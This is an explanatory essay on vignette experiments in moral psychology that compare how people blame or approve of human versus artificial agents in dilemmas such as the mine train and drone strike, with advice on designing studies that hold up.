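# Why vignette experiments on judging artificial agents contradict each other, and how to run one that holds up

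## What the experiments do and how their results conflict

Moral psychology studies how people judge right and wrong and decide who deserves blame. Since the mid-2010s, some researchers in the field have asked these questions about machines whose choices affect people. They rely heavily on vignette experiments, in which participants read a short story, usually online, and answer questions about it, while the researcher randomly varies details between versions. In these experiments, some participants read about a human making a choice, while others read about an artificial agent, meaning a robot, AI system or automated program that the story presents as choosing. The researcher keeps the rest of the story as close to identical as possible. The difference between the two sets of judgments is the agent effect.

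Some teams report that people judge a machine more harshly than a human who did the same thing, some report that people judge it more leniently, and some find no difference. Several teams also draw practical lessons about the design of social robots, AI in hospitals or responsibility for autonomous weapons, so it matters which results are reliable.

### The mine train

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first comparison of people's moral judgments about human and robot agents. It used a sacrificial dilemma, a story in which several people can be saved only by an act that kills one. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) printed the story in full. While checking the rail control system in a coal mine, either a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" notices four miners caught in a train with no brakes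 or steering. If the train continues, it will hit a wall and kill all four. If it is switched to a side rail, it will slow down and the four will live, but it will kill a miner working there, who is wearing a headset against the noise of a power tool. The repairman or robot then either switches the train or does not.

Two agents and two choices make four versions of the story. The survey software decides at random which version each participant reads. This random assignment spreads cautious people and science-fiction fans roughly evenly across the groups, so a difference between groups that is too large to be chance must come from the story. The 2016 experiments used a between-subjects design, in which each participant read about only one agent, rather than a within-subjects design, in which each participant judges both.

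After participants read the story, Malle and Scheutz first asked them whether the choice was morally wrong, yes or no, and had them type a reason. Then they asked how much blame the agent deserved, on a slider from "None at all" to "The most blame possible", and again asked why. In the 2015 experiments, participants also judged whether it was permissible for the agent to make the choice. Permissibility is a norm judgment, which concerns what an agent should or may do whether or not it has done it, while a blame judgment concerns an agent who has already chosen.

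The 2015 results differ by question, even for the same agent in the same story. Participants expected the robot more strongly than the repairman to sacrifice the one miner for the four, and they blamed the robot more for failing to do so. They generally thought it permissible for the repairman to make the sacrifice, but they blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

Malle and colleagues ran two online experiments with a small sample of 316 people in all. If each experiment divided its participants equally among all four versions, about 40 people read each version. According to Malle and Scheutz, about 30% of participants in these original studies rejected outright the possibility of an artificial moral agent. Most of the rest judged human and robot by the same criteria, such as the number of people saved and the agent's capacity to choose.

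A story like this can produce contradictory headlines, depending on which choice researchers ask about. As an invented example, suppose readers rate blame from 0 to 100. On average, they give the repairman 60 for switching the train and 40 for leaving it alone, and they give the robot 50 either way. A researcher who asked only about switching would report that people judge robots more leniently by 10 points, while one who asked only about leaving the train alone would report that they judge robots more harshly by 10. Averaged over both choices, the difference is zero. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the size or direction of one factor's effect (here, the agent) depends on another factor (the choice).

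### Seven studies side by side

Later studies used scenarios other than the mine, and in some of them participants judged an AI more harshly than a human. In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025), participants approved less when an AI doctor withdrew life support from a comatose patient than when a human doctor did. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), participants in one experiment blamed an AI more than a human for diverting a trolley, though they rated the two alike on some other measures.

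Milder judgments appear in both minor and serious cases. *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022) used everyday offences, such as a referee making bad calls for a favoured team. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) used a war crime. In its scenario, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot, either a man called Woods or an AI system called EMEX2, bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead.

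Two more teams found no agent effect. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, reused the mine train scenario. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, wrote stories in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm.

| Study | Story | Judgment | Design | People | Agent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues | Mine train | Blame for letting the four die | Online; human or robot, acting or not | 316 in two experiments | Harsher on the robot |
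| Laakasuo and colleagues | Doctor withdraws life support | Moral approval, six items | Between-subjects (first study) | 628 in the first study, 5,837 in all eight | Harsher on the AI |
| *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* | Trolley diverted onto one person | Morality, wrongness, permissibility, blame | Mixed (third experiment) | 626 in three experiments | Harsher on permissibility and blame; none on morality and wrongness |
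| Maninger and Shank | Everyday violations, six per reader | Wrongness, 5-point scale | Between-subjects (second study) | 281 | Milder: 3.41 for artificial agents, 3.56 for humans |
| Kneer and Christen | Pilot bombs surrendering soldiers | Wrongness and moral responsibility, 7-point scales | Between-subjects | 307 in the US, Japan and Germany | None on wrongness; milder on responsibility |
| Chen and Xie | Mine train | Permissible or not | Between-subjects | 1,002 across four versions | None: 71.1% for each agent |
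| Meier and colleagues | Driving, medicine, military | Blame | Human and machine in one story | 628 in three studies | None |

The last column doesn't show how large each effect is, and the sizes vary widely. To compare results across scales, researchers divide the gap between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. This gives a standardised effect size, usually written *d*; by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For the pilot's moral responsibility, Kneer and Christen found a *d* of 0.62 in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The gap in wrongness that Maninger and Shank found is also listed as "milder", but its *d* works out at about 0.1, roughly a tenth of the size.

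Each of these figures is an estimate from a limited sample, so it needs a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the 103 Americans who judged the pilot, the interval around 0.62 runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.0. The test for an interaction between country and agent did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.088), so the data don't settle whether the two countries differ, even though the American and German figures look far apart.

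### Two findings under one name

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Malle and Scheutz use "moral HR asymmetry" (HR for human-robot) for a pattern in which people blame a human more for sacrificing the one miner than for doing nothing, but blame a robot more for doing nothing than for the sacrifice. The blame asymmetry for inaction is the part of this pattern in which people blame a robot more than a human for refusing the sacrifice. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021), Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz later compared American and Japanese participants and found parallel judgments of robots in the two countries.

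Laakasuo and colleagues use "asymmetry effect" more broadly. In their summary of the field, people in many contexts scrutinise AI agents more severely than humans for the same decisions. This is an approval gap, meaning that people approve of a decision less when an artificial agent makes it.

An approval gap and a special penalty for inaction can each occur without the other. If people took 10 points of approval off every decision a machine made, there would be an approval gap but no special penalty for inaction. In the invented numbers above, the robot gets extra blame for inaction, but there is no gap on average. Machines can even be judged more harshly for inaction in one case and for action in another. The robot in the mine attracts extra blame when it leaves things as they are, while the AI doctor in the hospital loses approval for switching off life support, and the gap disappears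 when it keeps life support on. A paper that reports "no asymmetry" may therefore contradict only one of these literatures.

Later papers also describe the original study's result in different ways. The 2015 abstract compares agents, reporting that people blamed robots more than humans for refusing the sacrifice. Malle and Scheutz compare choices, reporting that people blamed the robot more for refusing than for acting. Laakasuo and colleagues report that people blamed the robot similarly for either choice, and blamed artificial agents more than humans overall. In their review *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) cover the last two accounts by writing that the human pattern is "eliminated or even reversed" for machines. These are different patterns of averages, so anyone trying to replicate "the asymmetry" would have to pick one.

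### Why two studies can disagree

Even when two studies use their terms in the same way, their results can conflict for three reasons: the researchers asked different questions, the effect varies with the conditions, or one of the results is due to chance.

More of the conflict than one might expect comes from studies asking different questions. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies in which people did not want machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine or war. Researchers often cite it alongside the blame studies, but it measured whether people want machines to decide. A person could object to letting a robot decide and still think it chose well. People can also agree on what an agent should do but blame humans and machines differently. In the drone-strike dilemma in *AI in the Sky*, more than 80% of participants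 said the agent should launch the missile, whether it was a human pilot or a machine. They still blamed humans and machines differently, depending on what the agent then decided. Malle's group has since examined this split between norms and blame in thirteen further studies, published in 2025. Kneer and Christen asked the same participants about both wrongness and responsibility. Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whoever did it, but held the AI pilot less responsible, so a study that asked only about wrongness would have reported a null result.

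Bonnefon and colleagues most often explain the conflicting results by true variation. In the experiments they review, people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, but feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. They tentatively suggest that people suspect a human, but not a machine, of discriminating on purpose. The crash result reverses when a human and a machine share control and both fail, with people putting most of the blame on the human. Bonnefon and colleagues say the reason for this is not yet clear.

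*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) offers a broader account, based on more than 80 randomised experiments, in which people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. This would explain why people blame a human less than a machine for a harmful accident, but more for an act that looks malicious. The account fits the crash and discrimination results well. It fits the war crime less well, because readers rated the act about equally wrong for both agents even though the human pilot's intentions could hardly have looked worse. No theory yet predicts where the effect will appear. Laakasuo and colleagues preregistered all eight of their experiments, filing their predictions before collecting the data, and then labelled the work exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently.

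Chance is the easiest explanation to underrate. With 40 readers in each of two groups, the 95% confidence interval around a standardised difference extends about 0.44 to either side. If two laboratories run the same experiment at that size, their estimates will differ by half a standard deviation or more about one time in nine by chance. One laboratory may then report a statistically significant effect (an interval that excludes zero) and the other a failure to replicate, even though both used the same story and the same kind of participants.

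The two mine train studies in the table show how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. Chen and Xie did not measure blame, so their results can't be compared with the main blame finding of 2015. They did ask whether the agent should redirect the train, which comes close to the 2015 finding about expectations. For the robot, 78.7% said yes, compared with 73.1% for the repairman, a difference that is not statistically significant. But with about 250 people per version, the confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 2 points lower for the robot to 13 points higher. The data are therefore consistent both with no true difference and with a fairly large one in the direction that Malle and colleagues reported.

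Wording may also have contributed. Chen and Xie describe the act as directing the train toward the single miner. Malle and Scheutz had deliberately used almost the same phrase as an alternative to the neutral "switch the train onto the side rail", because studies in their laboratory had shown that emphasizing the victims could eliminate the blame asymmetry. It is unclear whether this emphasis has the same effect on judgments of what the agent should do. An experiment could test this by using both wordings and all the questions with one large sample.

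## Choosing the judgment to measure

After writing a story about a robot, an experimenter still has to choose what to ask participants. They could be asked whether a robot should be making the decision, what it should do, what it may do, whether its choice was wrong, or how much blame or punishment it deserves. Researchers often treat the answers as interchangeable evidence of how people "morally judge" machines. For example, *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* contrasts the work of Komatsu and colleagues with the 2015 mine train experiments because Komatsu's participants judged wrongness no differently for a robot than for a human. But those participants, who were American and Japanese, did blame robots more for failing to intervene, which matches the 2015 results.

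### What each question asks people to judge

*Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) reviews what psychologists have measured as moral judgments and sorts it into four classes: evaluations, norm judgments, wrongness judgments and blame judgments. An evaluation is the simplest. It is the almost instant sense that something is good or bad, and people can have it about anything from a sound to a person. The other three need more information, and their rows in the table below follow Malle's account. The first and last rows cover two further questions that researchers often ask.

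| Question | Example for the mine train | What people judge | What they need to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Should a robot be making this decision? | A choice of decision maker | What kind of agent it is and what it can do |
| Norm | Should the robot switch the train? May it? | An act not yet done | The act and the rules that apply to it |
| Wrongness | Was it wrong to switch the train? | An intentional act already done | The act and the agent's state of mind, including its reasons |
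| Blame | How much blame does the robot deserve? | An agent, for an act or an accident | The outcome, its cause, the agent's intentions and reasons, and whether the agent could have prevented it |
| Punishment | How much punishment does the robot deserve? | A response to the agent | Blame, and what a penalty would consist of |

Readers can judge a human and a robot alike on one question and differently on another because each question brings in different considerations. To decide what a robot should do, readers have to consider the act and the rules. To decide how much blame it deserves afterwards, they also have to consider whether it had good reasons and could have avoided the harm, and they may judge these differently for a robot than for a repairman.

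There is some evidence that people distinguish between the classes. In an experiment that Malle describes, 65% of participants called it permissible to divert a trolley and sacrifice one person. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of those who learned that the agent had diverted it should have called the act wrong, but 49% did. Participants mostly cited consequences when explaining permissibility judgments, whereas they cited norms and the agent's thoughts more often when explaining wrongness judgments.

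Two other teams found nearly the same ratings whether they asked about wrongness, blame or permissibility. Malle replies that both teams described acts already done and used rating scales for every question, so participants may have treated the different questions as the same one. He offers this as speculation and calls for an experiment that separately varies the answer format and whether the act has already happened.

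People also link "should" and "may" less tightly than logic requires. An act that someone should do ought at least to be permissible, yet in Chen and Xie's mine train study, the share who said the robot should redirect the train was about 8 percentage points higher than the share who called this permissible. This difference is modest but larger than many agent effects, so two laboratories that use different verbs shouldn't expect the same figure.

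When a question doesn't fit the story, participants may answer a different one without telling the researcher. Malle discusses a study in which older adults gave harsher wrongness ratings than younger ones, although half of the events they rated were accidents. Since people normally call only intentional acts wrong, he suspects that participants switched to judging blame, specifically for negligence. A story about a malfunctioning robot can prompt the same switch. Participants could easily switch to blame when judging a human driver, who might have been careless, but not when judging the software.

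Approval ratings carry a different risk. According to Malle, they can pick up general discomfort or a sense of weirdness. An AI doctor who switches off life support is strange in a way that a human doctor isn't, so some of the approval gap that Laakasuo and colleagues found could be a reaction to that strangeness.

### Who should decide

The delegation question produces one of the largest gaps between ratings of humans and machines. In the first of their nine studies, Bigman and Gray told about 240 people that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. In a new car model, either a human driver or "an autonomous computer program" would make them. Without learning what the driver or program had decided, participants rated whether it was appropriate for this decision maker to make such decisions, whether it should be the one to do so, and whether someone should forbid it from doing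 so. On a combined five-point scale of permissibility, the human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80, a *d* of 1.60, which is twice the conventional threshold for a large effect.

When researchers described the outcome in later studies, people still thought it less appropriate for a machine to decide in medical and military cases, even when things turned out well. The aversion therefore can't rest only on a belief that machines will choose badly. Restricting the machine to advising a human reduced the aversion. Making the machine seem more expert also helped, but only when researchers made that advantage especially obvious. These findings don't conflict with studies in which people judge a human's act and a machine's act equally wrong, because participants in those studies judge the choice, not who should make it.

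*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* disputes that the aversion is general. People accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but reject the same decision by a machine. But they accept disobedience from both human and machine nurses when an order might violate the patient's autonomy. The argument is that if people objected to machine decisions as such, they would also object to the machine nurse's disobedience. This assumes that people's judgment of the nurse's decision also shows whether they want a robot nurse. A patient might prefer to have no robots on the ward and still think that a robot working there was right to disobey. To find out whether the aversion is general, a researcher would have to ask in both cases who should decide.

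### Equal obligations, unequal blame

*People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025) reports thirteen studies by Malle's group at Brown University and its collaborators. Participants held humans and robots to broadly similar norms but blamed humans less than robots for inaction. The researchers suggest that readers empathise with a human in an impossible position and make allowances for someone who can't bring himself to kill, while few readers imagine themselves as the robot. Their own evidence for this explanation is mixed, so the difference in blame for inaction is better supported than any explanation of it.

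The three studies in *AI in the Sky* had earlier found a similar split in a military setting. In the scenario, commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists preparing a suicide bombing, but a child has entered the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then launches the missile or cancels the strike. In the second and third studies, participants said what the agent should do before they learned what it did, and 80% to 83% wanted a launch, whichever agent they read about.

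Participants still blamed the pilot and the machines differently. In the first study, which began with 720 people, they blamed the pilot more for cancelling (*d* = 0.28) and slightly less for launching (*d* = 0.16). This is the reverse of the mine, where the robot gets more blame than the human for holding back. The second study found the same pattern as the first with the AI. In the third, the researchers called the drone "autonomous" only once, and the difference in blame between drone and pilot was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

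Malle and his co-workers explain the reversal by the chain of command. A pilot who cancels goes against an approved decision, and a pilot who launches can point to the commanders' approval, but readers may see a machine as outside the hierarchy. They tested this by giving some pilots full authority to decide. Readers had blamed the ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, on a scale of 0 to 100. For the pilot with full authority, the difference was 8.5 points. This reduction fell just short of significance (p = 0.07, against the usual threshold of 0.05), so it supports the explanation but doesn't establish it.

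Explaining one story by empathy and the other by obedience has a weakness, because a researcher who can choose any excuse for each story can explain a gap in either direction after seeing it. A better test would ask one group of readers how well each excuse fits the human and the machine in a new story, use their answers to predict the direction of the gap, and then measure blame in a second group.

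Similar proportions of readers thought each agent was obliged to launch, but the question didn't measure how strongly they felt. Someone could think both agents should launch and still regard it as a stricter duty for the pilot. That difference would raise the pilot's blame for cancelling without changing the percentages.

### When harm follows

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked about wrongness and blame in a story without a dilemma. Jarvis manages the potato fields of a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season leaves many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers.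 The researchers divided 513 participants among the resulting twelve versions, about 43 to each.

On average, participants rated the action about equally wrong for all three agents. They blamed the human and the company almost equally but the robot somewhat less, in every condition except the one where Jarvis neither knew of the danger nor did any harm. This matches Kneer and Christen's war crime study, where the type of agent had little effect on judgments of wrongness but a considerable effect on judgments of responsibility. Knowledge of the danger mattered far more than the type of agent, and greatly increased the blame all three received.

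People usually blame a human more when the same carelessness ends badly, but participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. The outcome clearly affected blame differently for the robot than for the other agents (p < 0.001 for the interaction), but it is much less certain that harm reduces blame for the robot. The reduction was just significant when the robot knew of the danger (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). Neither result would be significant after correcting for the two comparisons.

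In an earlier version of the paper, Stuart and Kneer offer three possible reasons. Once someone has suffered, readers may look for the human who is really responsible and avoid making the robot a scapegoat. They may use blame to teach, and see more point in teaching the robot's makers once the damage is done. Or they may want to make an example of somebody, and making an example of a robot doesn't influence other robots. All three imply that blame moves from the robot to people connected with it. The experiment can't show whether it did, because every question concerned Jarvis. Adding questions about the farming company and the robot's manufacturer would test this.

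### Responsibility and punishment

Many studies of machines ask about responsibility, a word that moral psychologists have largely stopped using. Malle lists four meanings for it: causing something, having a duty, being able to make moral decisions, and deserving blame. The ambiguity won't affect ratings of machines and humans equally. A reader who thinks it absurd to blame a robot can still agree that it was responsible for a crash, meaning that it caused the crash, and may give it a high responsibility rating. The same reader is more likely to take "responsible" as "to blame" when the driver is human.

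Such wording can have large effects. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, participants at first rated a human's moral responsibility and intention higher when an action had bad consequences than when it had good ones. The researchers then clarified the responsibility question and removed descriptions of the agent's mental states from the stories. The pattern reversed, and participants attributed more intention to both humans and robots when the consequences were good. Because the researchers made both changes, the reversal can't be attributed to the question alone. They suspect that readers default to charitable explanations when a story doesn't mention a guilty state of mind.

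Some researchers average ratings of blame and punishment. Malle advises against treating the two as equivalent, partly because participants asked about "punishment" may imagine anything from a fine to prison. The word is even harder to interpret for a robot, because reprogramming it, switching it off or taking it out of service could count as a penalty, a repair or a precaution.

In the three studies in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021), a small humanoid robot told the mine train story as its own experience and admitted that it had not flipped the switch. In one version it also expressed guilt and regret. Participants rated how much blame and punishment the robot deserved, from 1 to 7. For the miners' deaths, 108 Americans gave average ratings of 3.13 for blame and 2.64 for punishment, and 106 Dutch participants gave 2.59 and 2.18. Both groups were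 a little less inclined to punish the robot than to blame it, and not much inclined to do either, although the title suggests that people will punish a robot they don't blame.

The claim in the title comes from a different analysis, in which Lee and colleagues tried to predict each person's ratings from how much that person thought the robot could think and feel. In both online studies, those beliefs predicted punishment ratings to a statistically significant degree, but not blame ratings. This means punishment was easier to predict, not that it was more common. The contrast is also fragile, because the p-values in the American study were 0.004 for punishment and 0.07 for blame, and the researchers report no test of the difference. When they repeated the study with the robot in the room, they could predict neither judgment. None of the three studies included a human wrongdoer, so they can't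 show whether people punish robots and humans differently. A researcher who wants to measure that difference could list specific responses, such as retraining, suspension or compensation from the owner, and ask about each for both agents.

### Choosing the answer format

After choosing the judgment, the experimenter has to choose between a yes/no question and a scale. Ordinary language favours yes/no questions for norms. Malle searched a billion words of American English and found that people speak of degrees of "bad" far more often than they call something simply bad or not bad. He found no such tendency for "permissible" and similar words. Asking people to rate how permissible an act is from 1 to 7 may therefore push them toward some other judgment that does come in degrees.

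A yes/no question needs a larger sample than a scale does. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and the averages for human and robot differ slightly. To detect that difference equally reliably, a yes/no question that divides people in half needs about 1.6 times as many participants as a scale that records their opinions exactly. If 83% answer yes, as in the drone-strike dilemma, it needs about 2.2 times as many. A reasonable compromise is to ask for a yes or no first and then ask how strongly the participant holds that view.

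The format doesn't seem to explain the main contradictions, though. In the 2015 mine train experiments and the first drone-strike study, participants gave a yes/no answer on wrongness and rated blame on a scale, and both answers varied with the agent. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle asked 199 people the same two questions about a reworded mine train story and found no difference on either.

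Forced choices can create a preference that participants would not otherwise express. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online game published in 2018, players decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, for example a younger or an older person. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in a 2020 reply that players could not ask for equal treatment, and that most people choose it when a researcher offers it. Offering equal treatment gives people a respectable way to avoid a hard choice, whereas a forced choice can reveal a leaning, because players who don't care should split about evenly. But a leaning expressed under pressure is poor evidence of the policy people want. The same problem arises when researchers ask whether a human or a robot deserves more blame. Without an answer such as "the same", a faint preference shared by most participants looks like a strong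 consensus.

Blame also depends on whether participants rate each party separately or divide a fixed total among them. Suppose that participants rating each party separately, out of 100, would give 60 points to a human driver and 15 to the driver's employer. For a self-driving car, they would give 60 to the car, 60 to its manufacturer and 30 to its owner. These ratings would show no difference in blame between the human driver and the car. If participants with the same opinions instead divided 100 points in the same proportions, the human driver would get 80 and the car 40.

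Separate ratings don't entirely remove the influence of other culprits. In the third study by Meier and colleagues, blame for one party reduced blame for the other, whether the party was human or machine. It helps to ask about the same number of parties in both versions. For example, if the car version asks about a manufacturer and an owner, the human driver version can ask about a trainer and an employer.

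### Whether "blame" means the same thing for a machine

These comparisons assume that a rating of 50 means the same thing whichever agent the reader is judging. Readers may take "the most blame possible" to mean prison for a repairman but servicing for a robot. They might also blame the robot only loosely, as they would blame a traffic jam for making them late.

Stuart and Kneer tested a similar doubt about the word "knew". After the main questions, participants saw four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. If participants had credited the robot with knowledge only as a figure of speech, they should have preferred "knew" in quotation marks or the weaker "had information" for the robot. The pattern of responses did not differ significantly between agents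 (p = 0.39). With so few participants per version, the study could have missed a small difference, and some participants may not have noticed the quotation marks. A version for blame could ask whether the robot deserves blame, deserves "blame" in quotation marks, caused the harm, or malfunctioned.

Another approach is to change a fact that ought to matter and see whether blame changes equally for both agents. If blame for a robot is real blame, it should rise when the robot knew of the danger and fall when it could not have prevented the harm. In the Jarvis story, knowledge raised blame overall, but it is unclear whether the effect was equal for all three agents (p = 0.058).

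A third check is to ask several related questions, such as whether the agent deserves blame, is at fault and deserves criticism. The researcher can then test for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying attitude would give the same answers for a human as for a robot. If the robot's "at fault" ratings are high compared with its ratings on the other two questions, readers are probably taking "at fault" to mean "faulty", and the researcher should drop that question. But if readers rate robots 10 points lower on every question for reasons unrelated to blame, the test cannot distinguish this from a real difference in blame.

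Differences in how people use the scale might explain why the mine and the drone strike gave opposite results. According to Scheutz and Malle, participants in the 2015 experiment gave the human 60 points of blame for diverting the train and 12 for leaving it alone. They gave the robot 40 and 29, both between the human's ratings. In the drone-strike dilemma, the human's ratings were also further apart than the machine's, although cancelling the strike drew the most blame. In both stories, then, the choice affected blame less when the agent was a machine. People may care less about what a machine chooses, but the same pattern would appear if some participants were unsure what it means to blame a machine and chose ratings near the middle of the scale.

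Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. When the 2015 participants gave yes/no answers on wrongness, 49% called the human's action wrong and 15% called his inaction wrong. For the robot, the figures were 13% for action and 30% for inaction. Uncertainty would shrink the difference between action and inaction, not reverse it. The thirteen later studies also found the gap between human and robot specifically for inaction, whereas a general drift toward the middle of the scale would affect ratings of both choices. A researcher can check for this drift by asking participants how sure they are of each blame rating. If uncertainty is pulling the robot's two ratings together, they should be further apart among the most confident participants.

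## Describing the artificial agent

Readers are uncertain about blaming a machine partly because they learn so little about it. In the mine train story, they know only that it is "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot". They have to guess how good its judgment is, whether it could have acted differently, and whether someone at the company decided in advance what it would do. "The robot" combines a label, a level of ability, a degree of autonomy (how far the machine decides without people) and a set of makers. A researcher who changes only the label may also change what readers believe about the rest.

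Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) describe the general problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. A researcher can isolate the effect of one attribute only if readers of every version hold the same beliefs about everything else in the story's background. They often don't. For example, people who learn that a country is a democracy also change their beliefs about where it is, so if they oppose attacking it, they may be reacting to its supposed location. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because it balances the groups of readers but not what they infer from different stories.

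### Mentioning the engineers

The clearest demonstration with a moral dilemma comes from Chen and Xie. In August 2025 they recruited 1,002 US adults, using quotas to approximate the population by sex, age and ethnicity, and gave each participant one of four versions of the mine train story. The first version had the repairman and the second had the robot. The third had the same robot but added that the company's engineers had programmed it. The fourth also had the programmed robot, but asked whether it was permissible for the engineers to program it to direct the train toward the single miner, and whether they should do so.

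| Who participants judged | Permissible | p, compared with robot | Should | p, compared with robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 0.988 | 73.1% | 0.143 |
| Robot | 71.1% | – | 78.7% | – |
| Robot, engineers mentioned | 61.8% | 0.029 | 68.3% | 0.008 |
| Engineers | 62.9% | 0.053 | 65.3% | 0.001 |

Mentioning the robot's programmers lowered permissibility ratings by about 9 points. A laboratory using the third version would have reported that people judge robots more harshly than humans (p = 0.027), while one using the second would have reported no difference.

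The size of the drop is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 17 points. The permissibility results would not remain significant after a strict correction for the five pairs that Chen and Xie compared, although the test across all four versions was significant (p = 0.034). The evidence is stronger for the "should" question (p = 0.006 across the four versions), but the drop there is clear only in comparison with the plain robot, which had the highest figure. Neither the programmed robot (p = 0.233) nor the engineers (p = 0.058) differed significantly from the repairman.

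Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may object to programming because it turns a tragic exception into a standing rule for every future case, or they may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. Participants' written reasons, which the researchers sorted with the help of a language model, give the second explanation a little support. Objections to a robot making life-or-death decisions rose from 7.6% of answers about the plain robot to 12.4% when the description mentioned the engineers. That increase is about half the size of the drop in permissibility, so this objection probably doesn't explain the whole drop, though some people may have had it without writing it down.

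A further experiment could test whether people object to the standing rule or to the machine. If they object to the rule, approval should also fall for a repairman who diverts the train because the company's emergency manual requires it. If they object only to the machine, the manual should make little difference.

Chen and Xie found no sign that the engineers mattered less to people who knew more about AI, used it more or had formal training in it (p = 0.70 for permissibility and 0.34 for "should"). Such a difference is plausible, because people who know a lot about AI might think of the engineers anyway. Tests of this kind need large samples, so Chen and Xie could have missed a modest difference.

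"Programmed" is vague. It could mean that engineers wrote an explicit instruction to sacrifice one person for four, or that they trained the robot on data without ever considering runaway trains. As Chen and Xie point out, people may regard an explicit instruction as more deliberate and judge it more strictly. It is unknown whether participants made this distinction, or which kind of programming they had in mind. A researcher who mentions programmers should therefore specify what the programmers did.

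### What the label changes

Langer and colleagues tested labels directly in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021). They suspected that terminology affects how people see decision-making software and might affect whether studies replicate. In their first experiment, 397 people gave their impressions of such systems under ten different labels. In the second, 622 people evaluated workplace decisions made by either a human manager or a system with one of six labels. When the decisions were about assigning work, trust ratings for four of the labels differed significantly from those for the manager, but ratings for "robot" and "computer program" did not. Whether a study reported an agent effect could therefore have depended on the label it used.

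This doesn't prove that people trust a "robot" more or less than a system with one of the other four labels. The results for two labels can fall just on either side of the significance threshold even if the labels differ very little in their effect. To show that labels matter, a researcher has to compare them directly, which takes more participants than comparing each label with a human. The size of the effect also may not carry over to a sacrificial dilemma, because these judgments were about management decisions in which nobody dies.

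In later work on labels, *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) found in two preregistered studies that people preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot". This supports the broad claim that terminology matters, but it doesn't replicate the comparison with a human manager.

Malle and Scheutz tested a label in some versions of their 2016 mine experiments, calling the agent "an advanced state-of-the-art Artificial Intelligence (AI)" that noticed the train through surveillance cameras. Participants blamed this AI in much the same pattern as the human repairman, more for acting than for not acting. In two of the three experiments, they blamed a mechanical-looking robot in a different pattern from the human. The researchers suspected in 2016 that most people had no clear picture of an "AI" and fell back on what would be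 right or wrong for anyone, but public ideas of AI have changed since then.

The label also affected how many people accepted the agent as a target of blame. When the third experiment included pictures, 45% of participants rejected the AI as a target, compared with 26% for the two robots (p = 0.019). Average blame for the "AI" and the "robot" therefore combined people who judged the agent and people who refused to in different proportions.

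### When readers don't believe the description

If readers fill gaps with their own assumptions, the obvious remedy is to say more. Hristova and Grinberg took this as far as it can go, by describing a robot that is human in everything but its material. In their story, a loaded trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workers in a metallurgical plant, and the agent can stop it only by dropping another worker, or a container he is standing on, into its path. The agent is one of three:

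- Cyril, a man about whom participants learn nothing else;
- Keido, a humanoid robot in the year 2050 that "perceives, thinks, feels and make decisions like a human";
- MARK21, a fully automated management system, also in 2050, which makes its own decisions using the most advanced algorithms.

In *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?*, Hristova and Grinberg (2016) analysed answers from 328 people, each of whom read one version. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated blame at 2.5 for the humanoid robot, 3.1 for the human and 3.2 for the automated system. The robot's rating was significantly lower than the system's (p = 0.007), but not quite significantly lower than the human's (p = 0.058).

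The 2016 paper includes the results of an earlier one, Hristova and Grinberg's *Should Robots Kill?*, and adds judgments of inaction, so the two papers are not independent confirmation. The earlier paper also found the least blame for the robot, among 159 people who read that the agent had acted. The robot's rating was 2.4, compared with 3.1 for the human and 3.0 for the system, but in the earlier data alone it did not differ significantly from either.

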